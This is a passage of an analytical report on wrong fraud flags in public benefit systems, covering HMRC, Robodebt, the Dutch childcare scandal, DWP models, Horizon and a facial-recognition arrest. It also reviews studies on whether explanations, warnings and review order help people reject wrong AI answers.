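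The remaining checks excluded people who had died, had stopped receiving child benefit, were already under enquiry, or worked abroad for the government. They removed 5% of the 40,537 matches, and none tested whether a parent had come home. A member of staff acted on each case, but with little or no evidence beyond the travel match about where the family lived. HMRC opened more than 5,000 enquiries in the busiest week of October and suspended payments as soon as it opened each one.

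Parents learned of the suspension from a letter, which gave them a month to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. Those who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Parents who did not reply lost the benefit.

By mid-October, phone calls, press reports and complaints from MPs had made the problem obvious. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month and ran a simpler payroll check on the suspended claims, which led it to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. MPs called its approach "cavalier", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

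HMRC has revised the number of wrongly suspended parents several times. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that 17,048 of the roughly 23,800 parents had been entitled to the money. *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of HMRC's later correction, reports that this figure was too high because HMRC had counted some cases that it had assessed but never opened. In the latest count, sent to the committee in September, Marks (2026) reports that about 14,400 parents (60%) were entitled and 9,300 were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were entitled.

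HMRC backdated the payments it restored. It had settled 93% of the eligible claims by the end of December, but could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average. It also handled more than 22,500 phone calls about the exercise.

### Burden of proof and silence

In each case, an agency found a mismatch between records and made the claimant explain it, often under suspicion of dishonesty. The innocent explanations were common and easy to foresee. People who claim unemployment benefits have usually had weeks without wages, and many travellers return by a different route. The Home Office had warned HMRC that its data could not establish residency without further enquiries.

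These agencies required claimants to disprove the accusations against them, although accusers normally have to prove their case and the agencies often had easier access to the evidence. HMRC already held the payroll records that cleared thousands of parents, and Centrelink could have asked employers for payslips. The agencies also searched years of old claims, which made the accusations even harder to disprove because few people keep every payslip or boarding pass.

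HMRC considered it less burdensome to question the parents it had flagged than to ask every family to confirm its eligibility regularly. That is a reasonable argument for sending the flagged parents a letter, but not for stopping their payments before they could answer.

The agencies also counted people's silence against them. Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent than innocent ones. When MiDAS posted a questionnaire to an account that nobody opened, both groups were equally unlikely to reply, so the lack of an answer was no evidence of guilt. Failing to appeal was weak evidence too. Claimants settled only 4,955 cases through appeals, and the agency reversed 70% of the 62,784 unappealed findings when it reviewed them.

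The British letters are a less clear case, because a family that had emigrated was probably less likely to answer. Of about 10,000 enquiries still open at the end of December, HMRC eventually decided some 8,300 against the parent and 1,600 in the parent's favour. These figures seem to give only limited support for treating silence as a warning sign, because HMRC recorded parents who didn't reply as ineligible, and its totals do not separate them from parents it had shown to be living abroad.

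Simple rules were enough to produce these errors, without machine learning. Michigan and Australia divided wages by a number of weeks or fortnights, and Britain looked for a missing return flight. Anyone at the agencies could have tested these rules on a seasonal worker or a traveller from Belfast. The people accused had more trouble spotting the mistake because the notices didn't explain it.

### The case for automation

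Governments do lose large sums to fraud and error. The National Audit Office estimates that they cost British taxpayers £55 billion to £81 billion in 2023–24, only a fraction of which the government detects. Gilman cites estimates that criminals took $100 billion to $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of everything paid out. But organised groups using stolen identities committed much of that theft, and averaging a real worker's wages would not catch them.

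Child benefit is one example of why agencies need outside data. HMRC lost about £270 million of child benefit to fraud and error in 2024–25, or 2% of what it paid. After approving a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so it can easily miss that the family has moved abroad.

The travel match worked fairly well when staff checked payroll records first. In the pilot, HMRC found an ineligible claim in 61% of the 3,656 enquiries, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments and that the full programme would save £14 for every pound spent, when the government normally expects at least £3.

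HMRC also estimates that the flawed rollout saved £60 million, though it had expected £128 million in the first year. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, and child benefit for one child is about £1,400 a year, so the estimate must include several years of payments for many families. Its accuracy depends partly on how long those payments would otherwise have continued. HMRC has not yet calculated how much it spent on correcting the rollout.

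Michigan's agency had to refund $20.8 million after its reviews, so it gained far less than the rise in penalties suggested. The Australian royal commission concluded that Robodebt had cost the government more than it saved.

HMRC restarted its programme in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, includes ferry and rail journeys in the travel data it matches, and gives parents at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed enquiries involved ineligible claims, up from 39% in the first rollout. That share could still rise, because ineligible claims took longer to settle the first time.

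## Do human investigators catch wrong fraud flags?

Human reviewers can miss many wrong fraud flags, though agencies and banks often defend their software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had also gone to an investigator, which was still a smaller share than for findings the computer had issued alone. Whether a reviewer catches a wrong flag depends largely on what other evidence she has and which question she is trying to answer.

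### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded full repayment, often of tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013 the authorities used a "risk classification model" to help choose whom to investigate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and partly adjusted its own scoring as it processed more cases. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without it received higher scores.

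The authorities suspended payments to the parents the model selected and then investigated those parents. Officials could not see what information had produced a score, so they could not tell whether a parent's nationality had contributed to it.

Even an official who ignored the score could have penalised innocent parents, because the rules treated small errors so harshly. A missing signature on a childcare contract could lead to a demand for a large sum. If 20% of all claims contain a small error, an official who checks 1,000 randomly chosen claims will find errors in about 200, and random selection will seem to be a useful way to detect fraud. Lighthouse Reports describes similar consequences in Rotterdam, where flagged welfare recipients lost part or all of their benefits over small errors.

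The authorities also had to show that fraud detection paid for itself. Amnesty International says this gave them an incentive to seize money whether or not the accusation was correct. Parents who asked which document was missing or wrong often got no answer, so they couldn't correct the mistake.

The model was only part of the problem, since the false accusations began eight years before it came into use and the harsh rules would have remained without it. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) stresses that the scandal involved the tax authority's whole way of working.

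### Careful checks on an unfairly chosen group

Reviewing each case carefully does not correct bias in the choice of cases. Suppose an agency pays benefits to 10,000 citizens and 10,000 non-citizens, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an error. It checks 500 citizens and 2,000 non-citizens. Investigators who never make a mistake will penalise about 50 citizens and 200 non-citizens. Each decision is correct, so an investigator going through the files one by one would not notice the bias.

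The Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the childcare model was discriminatory. But removing nationality from a model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants scored more than 350,000 students using a simple rule with three inputs: their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rule disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. The disparity went unnoticed for over ten years. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

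### Hiding the flag from the reviewer

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tries to prevent its staff from deferring to its model for advance benefit payments. According to the department's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the employee who reviews a request does not see a risk score or learn that the model selected it. The department also mixes in some randomly chosen low-risk requests. Employees therefore have to judge each request on other evidence, although they might still assume that most requests they receive are suspicious.

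A wrong flag also does less damage here than it did in the Netherlands. When staff approve a flagged request, the claimant typically waits one day longer for the money. Before the department introduced the model and other data-driven checks, every claimant had to attend an appointment first.

The assessment compares how often the model flagged different groups and how often staff then refused the payment. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group.

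| Group | Compared with | Rate of flagging | Share of flagged requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-UK nationals** | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| **Aged 16–24** | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| **Aged 55–65** | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| **People reporting an illness** | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The staff do not seem to have simply approved the model's choices. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a much smaller share of the older group's flagged requests.

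Staff refused about the same share of flagged requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals. If staff judged the requests correctly, the flags were about equally accurate for both groups. But staff who were too suspicious of non-UK nationals could have produced the same result. Even if every refusal was correct, honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to face a check.

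In August 2026, the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, said confidential information from the department had satisfied it that nationality is not a factor in the model. Its decision, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), concludes that the EU citizens the IMA protects face no increased risk of disadvantage. The Dutch student grants case shows that leaving nationality out of a model isn't enough to establish this. The department's figures don't show whether the conclusion is right either, because they combine EU citizens with all other non-UK nationals.

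The department also says the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It says the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half the sample was high-risk, the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the model's, so the model could be at most twice as effective. The department may have weighted the results or drawn the same percentage from each group, but it doesn't say which in the assessment.

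For this figure, the department counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the payment, so a wrong refusal makes the model look better. The model is also trained on past outcomes, according to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. If staff wrongly refuse certain kinds of request, the model may learn to flag more of them.

Trendall reports that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. The department credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud. It won't disclose how widely it uses the model, so outsiders can't work out what share of flagged requests its staff reject.

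### Is a one-in-three hit rate bad?

The department also ranks housing benefit claims and pays councils to review those with the highest scores. The scoring weighs characteristics such as age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy, without using machine learning. Runnymede Borough Council's *Housing Benefit accuracy* explains that the score predicts whether a claimant's circumstances have changed, so a high score does not necessarily point to fraud.

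In a pilot, 64% of the claims flagged as high-risk were incorrect. In practice, the share was 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). More than 200,000 people with correct claims had to go through a review.

These figures are disappointing compared with the pilot, but they also show that council staff rejected many flags. In 2022 Rybaruk wrote that the scores came with minimal data and usually without a clear reason. Dutch officials were not given reasons either, but their rules could turn a small mistake into an enormous debt, whereas council staff had to establish what the claimant was entitled to and recalculate it if necessary.

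One in three is a good hit rate only if the councils would have found far fewer errors by choosing claims at random. If 10% of all housing benefit claims were wrong, reviews guided by the score would have found errors more than three times as often as random checks, but the score would have added very little if 30% were wrong. The nearest general figure is that 3.3% of benefit spending in 2024–25 was overpaid, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. But that figure measures money across all benefits, and many claims can be slightly wrong without adding much to the total.

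In 2021–22, full reviews saved £2.71 for each pound spent, with a hit rate of 34%. If each error saves the same amount however councils find it, reviews break even at a hit rate of about 12.5% (34% ÷ 2.71). So if fewer than one claim in eight is wrong, random reviews would lose money, and reviews are worthwhile only because councils use the score to choose which claims to check.

One possible explanation, among several, for the fall from 64% is that councils went further down the ranked list than the pilot did. Claims further down should contain fewer errors. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions* tells councils with too few high-risk claims to consider the next highest scores. A hit rate can therefore fall because a council has money for more reviews, even if the scoring is as good as before.

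The savings do not include the burden on claimants. The Guardian reports that the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, looked at a sample of 11 councils and found no evidence that such tools had harmed claimants. But reviews can go wrong, as in a case described in Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit*, which was suspected to involve the scoring system. The council conceded that its decision was unlawful and paid more than £19,000 in backdated benefit, but only after it received draft court papers.

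In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed that it was testing machine learning to choose Universal Credit claims for "targeted case reviews". Staff will still make the decisions, and some selection criteria will stay secret, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department already carries out more than a million reviews a year and gives claimants 14 days to supply evidence, but only 21% of them find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*.

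Better selection could spare many claimants an unnecessary review. At a 21% hit rate, a million reviews find 210,000 errors and put 790,000 people through an unnecessary check. At 35%, 600,000 reviews would find as many errors, and 390,000 of them would be unnecessary. To show that the software works, the test needs to compare the claims it selects with randomly chosen claims and with those selected by the present method.

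### Experiments with officials

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than an identical one from a human expert, even when other evidence contradicts it. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. None showed that people followed the algorithm more than the expert, which agrees with what Gaube and colleagues found among doctors.

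The second experiment did find that participants were more willing to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. In fraud work, it would mean reviewers are less likely to correct a flag when it confirms what they suspect about a group.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare scandal, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have known what a good answer looked like, so the result is limited evidence of how officials behave with a real queue of cases.

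Evidence from ordinary work is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions at an American hotline for reports of child abuse, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's allegations to consider. This doesn't prove that staff would notice when a correctly calculated score is misleading.

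### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used false identity documents to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on a fake ID through facial recognition software, which suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a match. They passed the lead to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the banks' surveillance pictures to the software, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

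Even a correct match could not identify the thief. It might show whose face was on the card, but a thief can carry a card with someone else's photograph. A search of a large database is also likely to turn up lookalikes. Software that wrongly matches only one person in a million will still produce about 100 false matches when it compares a photograph with 100 million people.

A detective sought a warrant for Lipps, the State's Attorney's office reviewed the case and a judge approved the arrest. Police in Tennessee arrested her on July 14. She says she had never been to North Dakota, and her lawyers have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had. According to her lawsuit, she did not look like the woman in the surveillance footage, and no bank employee had identified her.

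Three sets of officials had therefore accepted the case against her. This gave her less protection than three independent checks would, because a prosecutor or judge who reads a detective's summary depends on what the detective has checked. The West Fargo police had the same lead but charged nobody, saying they lacked the evidence, so the software's suggestion alone did not make the arrest inevitable.

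On December 12, Lipps's lawyer told the Fargo police about her alibi. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. On December 23, the authorities agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail the next day after almost six months, according to Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). The match was only one of the reasons she spent so long in custody. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that part of her time in a Tennessee jail also involved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. She had also contested her transfer to North Dakota. Fargo police said they did not learn until December 5 that she had been in their local jail since October 30.

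The police chief at first defended the investigation, then admitted in March 2026 that his department had made mistakes. The department stopped using West Fargo's facial recognition results, and its policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (Fargo Police Department, 2026), now requires a monthly review of how officers use the technology and what happens in those cases. Lipps sued the city and the detective in September, and the courts have not yet ruled on her claims. Prosecutors could still charge her again if new evidence appeared. Her lawyer said the authorities had never formally withdrawn their suspicion (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

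### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

Lipps could use her bank records to show where she had been, but Britain's subpostmasters, who ran post office branches, had to challenge the accounting records used against them. From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, to calculate how much money each branch should have. If a branch held less, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay the difference. Faults in Horizon had caused some of these shortfalls.

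Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. The Post Office, which was also the supposed victim and the investigator, brought about 700 of the prosecutions. In many cases its investigators took the shortfall Horizon showed as proof of a loss, without establishing that any money had gone missing.

English law made computer evidence hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The repealed requirement could be a pointless burden when nobody had reason to doubt a record. But under the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records that might contain it.

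Even when software is generally reliable, a software error can be the most likely explanation for a particular shortfall. If 50 out of 10,000 subpostmasters steal money in a year, and the software creates a false shortfall at 1% of branches, there will be about 150 shortfalls. Two-thirds of them will be false, so a court that presumes each shortfall is real will usually be wrong.

When their cases were considered separately, each subpostmaster had seemed to be dishonest and making excuses. More than 500 eventually sued together, and in 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024, and the following year the government asked for views on changing the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

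The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 Post Office staff during the Horizon period. DWP says Horizon data was not essential to any of these cases because it relied on direct evidence, such as surveillance, handwriting and stolen benefit books found at branches. If this is correct, its investigators had the independent evidence that many of the Post Office's cases lacked. In 2026 DWP began recruiting an independent reviewer to assess how it handled the cases.

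### How banks clear alerts

Bank analysts have the opposite problem, because they see so many false alarms that they may dismiss a real one. The best public figures are about suspected money laundering. The Bank Policy Institute, an American industry group, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports.

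These figures don't measure how often analysts were right. An alert that an analyst closes may have been a false alarm or a crime the analyst missed, and a lack of follow-up doesn't prove that the customer was innocent.

There is little reliable public data on how long analysts spend on each alert, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from the survey. The banks employed about 14,000 people on this kind of compliance work. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, that comes to just over an hour and a half per alert. The real average must be lower, because the same employees also check new customers and write the reports.

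In October 2026 the British government required banks to start flagging accounts to benefit investigators when they suggest a claimant may have too much in savings or have stayed abroad too long. According to DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, such a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", and staff may not decide a claim on a flag alone. Whether this rule protects claimants will depend on what other evidence staff look for.

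### Why wrong flags are hard to correct later

When a radiologist recalls a woman because of a suspicious patch, a biopsy can usually show whether it is cancer. Fraud investigators rarely have a comparable test for intent. The only recorded outcome is often the investigator's own decision, which may have been wrong for the same reason as the flag.

The person flagged knows most about the case but may also be unable to help investigators catch a mistake. American banks are not allowed to tell a customer that they have reported her to the government. A benefit claimant may be asked for documents without learning why the agency chose her, so she can't point out that the software has confused her with somebody else. Agencies argue that full explanations would help fraudsters avoid detection. That is a fair reason to keep a scoring formula secret, but it rarely justifies withholding the fact that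 a claimant needs to correct.

Some agencies don't keep the records needed to find wrong fraud flags later. When Amnesty International asked Denmark's welfare agency for the outcomes of its fraud models, the agency replied that it continually overwrites its information on high-risk cases, according to GIJN's *How We Did It*. Without those records, the agency can't count how many of the people it flagged were innocent.

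## Which safeguards help people reject wrong answers and accept right ones?

Hospitals, agencies and software makers try to prevent overreliance by explaining automated answers, adding warnings, or changing who looks at a case first. A useful safeguard reduces people's acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones.

When software is accurate, the test has to be stricter, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a safeguard lowers acceptance of wrong answers by d0 and acceptance of right answers by d1. By the formula for joint accuracy, it improves decisions only if

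(1 − a) × h0 × d0 > a × (1 − h1) × d1

The hospital software is right in 90% of cases. The doctor is right in 70% of the cases the software gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. A safeguard helps her only if 0.06 × d0 exceeds 0.27 × d1. If it makes her reject one more percentage point of the right answers, it must also make her reject more than 4.5 additional points of the wrong ones.

Experiments can hide this problem. If researchers make half of the answers wrong, a safeguard needs to reduce acceptance of wrong answers by only half a point for each point it reduces acceptance of right ones, so making people more suspicious of every answer improves accuracy. Lowering both acceptance rates by 20 points made the hospital's doctor less accurate, but in such an experiment it would raise her accuracy by 3 points.

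### Explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's output. Other software shows similar images with the same label. In fraud detection, a feature list shows which facts about a payment, such as a new delivery address, raised or lowered its score the most. An LLM can write out reasons in ordinary sentences. All of these explanations support the answer the software has already given, whether or not it is right.

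*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the study that Columbia DBMI described, compared several kinds of explanation. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI classifier was right about ten of the 12. All participants saw its prediction and confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

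| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction only** | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| **Prediction and heat map** | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| **Prediction and similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| **Prediction and LLM's reasons** | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Participants who saw explanations followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so none of the explanations helped them reject wrong answers. The LLM's reasons had the largest effect in both cases. Non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report on the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August.

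The LLM's reasons still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right on about five of every six images. If the effects stayed the same, giving reasons would be worse than giving the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. Participants averaged only 75.8% with help, but would have scored 83.3% by copying every prediction. The reasons seem to have helped mainly by making people copy the AI more often.

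The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. This rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 when they also saw the LLM's reasons. Chance could explain the difference between the two gains, since its confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the reasons to 4 points better.

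Xu and colleagues think the physicians resisted wrong predictions because of their expertise, which fits the finding that medical students relied on the AI more in the same task. However, the physicians named the right condition only about one time in nine, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much.

The LLM's reasons did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the reasons and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong.

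The format of a written explanation may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats for LLM explanations in radiology. According to a trade summary, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors use such lists all the time, so a familiar format is not necessarily safe.

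Doctors' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations work. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted the software more and felt surer of their diagnoses when it gave explanations. Xu and colleagues note that the experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between AI with and without explanations. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), reports a more favourable result.

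### Explanations for fraud analysts

Two experiments have tested explanations with professional fraud analysts, using real orders from the same online retailer. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021), three analysts accepted or declined orders about which the retailer's model was uncertain. They worked first from the order details alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the addition of a list of the six features that had most influenced the score. The researchers tried three methods of producing these lists, so the last row gives ranges.

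| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order details** | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| **Details and score** | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| **Details, score and feature list** | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 |

The score made analysts faster but less accurate, though the evidence for the drop in accuracy was fairly weak (p = 0.08). Every order came from the narrow band where the model was unsure, so the score could add little to the details. The feature lists seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the difference was not significant. Analysts did no better with the lists than with the details alone. They always completed the stages in the same sequence, so practice or boredom may also have affected the results.

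Another weakness of the experiment was that half of its orders were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the orders analysts normally review. The analysts accepted roughly three-quarters of all the orders in the experiment, a rate that would have been more sensible in their ordinary work. Counting correct decisions also gives a fraudulent $20 order the same weight as a fraudulent $2,000 one.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, the real fraud rate and 500 orders for each condition. Analysts could also pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they could at work. Instead of counting correct decisions, the researchers measured lost money:

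percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue that perfect decisions would have earned

The losses included customers who might never return after the retailer declined an honest order. Some analysts saw random or irrelevant explanations, so the researchers could test whether an explanation's content mattered or only its presence. They found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods improved analysts' decisions more than the score alone. The result may not apply to explanations designed for a particular kind of fraud, which the researchers recommend trying.

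Banks can now ask an LLM to write the reasons for a fraud alert. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) tested three models on 20 alerts about money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Reviewers rated the explanations' factual accuracy from 1 to 5, and the models averaged 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55. All 20 alerts were about confirmed mules, so the ratings don't show what the models would write about an innocent customer.

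*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a test in which an LLM investigated simulated transactions and could overrule a conventional classifier. The two disagreed eight times, and in six of those cases the LLM replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. It wrote a coherent justification every time. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but an analyst who read only the justifications would have had trouble identifying the six mistakes.

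### When checking is cheaper than solving

Explanations tend to reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the task. A person may need several minutes to find a way through a large maze, but if the software draws its route on the maze, they need only a few seconds to see that the line crosses a wall. If the software describes the route in three paragraphs instead, checking it takes about as much effort as solving the maze, and a busy person may accept the answer unchecked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which researchers gave people simulated AI advice on mazes and recorded how often they accepted wrong predictions that came with explanations.

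This could explain many of the disappointing results. A heat map shows a doctor where the classifier found its evidence, but she still has to judge for herself whether the mole is cancerous. A feature list shows an analyst why an order scored 580, but he still has to work out whether it is fraudulent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

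Better explanations would give users a fact they can check. Suppose a bank's alert shows that a customer's card was used to buy petrol in Leeds 20 minutes before it was used to buy a meal in Madrid. The analyst can look up both payments to see whether one was an online order. Under Robodebt, the fruit picker could have found the mistake in seconds if Centrelink had told her it had spread her wages evenly over the year.

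Facts that are easy to check can also distract a doctor from one that is missing. An LLM might list four true findings that fit a heart attack and leave out the one that points to pericarditis. A doctor who verified all four would feel she had checked the diagnosis. Explanations also don't help when the software fails to mark a tumour, because it gives no explanation for something it didn't mark.

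### Warnings and confidence cues

A warning can be a general reminder that the software makes mistakes or a signal about a particular answer. General reminders may make people less likely to accept right answers as well as wrong ones. A signal could work better if it is more likely to appear beside a wrong answer than a right one.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested both together. The researchers, including several from the original trial with planted errors, gave 72 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They had inserted serious errors into the advice for three cases. Half the physicians saw only the advice, while the others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a traffic light for each case.

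Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave the advice a confidence rating, and the average determined the colour of the light. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is promising for an inexpensive addition to the screen, but it is an average over cases with sound and flawed advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores in those rose by about 15 points, and the warnings helped physicians reject wrong advice without lowering their scores when the advice was right. But physicians who had merely become more suspicious of all advice could also have scored higher overall, because half of it was wrong. Separate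 results for the two kinds of case would show which happened. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, since physicians saw both or neither.

The red or green light shown with an answer can itself be wrong. Suppose that without the light, doctors accept 50 of a system's 100 wrong answers. With it, they accept 20% of the wrong answers marked red and 90% of those marked green. If the light marks 80 of the 100 wrong answers red, doctors accept 34 instead of 50. If it marks only 40 red, they accept 62, more than they would without the light.

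The light would probably perform worse in a clinic than it did with planted errors. The researchers inserted these errors into advice that ChatGPT had otherwise got right, so a second LLM had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the models that rate its advice may miss it because their training has the same gap, and one of the three raters was the same model that gave the advice.

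Requiring 100% confidence for a green light should keep false reassurance rare if the models' confidence is well calibrated, but it often isn't. This rule may also give many correct answers an orange or red light. Physicians who see such warnings all day could start ignoring them, as hospital staff do with sepsis alerts, but a session with six cases is too short to show whether this happens.

More detailed signals of an AI's uncertainty are not necessarily better, and people can rely on such signals too much. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three ways of showing how unsure an LLM was. Marking uncertainty in individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marking it in the relationships asserted in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. A single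 rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

### Who judges first

Judging a case before seeing the software's answer may make clinicians resist right answers as well as wrong ones.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared consulting an AI before and after making a diagnosis. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six of the cases that Goh and colleagues had used. The AI, a version of GPT-4, analysed each case, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis at the start. The others first wrote down their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then consulted the AI and could revise them.

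Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it second averaged 75% on their first answers, which is the figure for physicians without AI, and 82% after seeing it. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group's final score.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. But the researchers planted no errors, and seeing the AI's answer sooner will help more when the AI is usually right. The trial therefore does not show which order makes wrong answers easier to reject. Physicians who consulted the AI second improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

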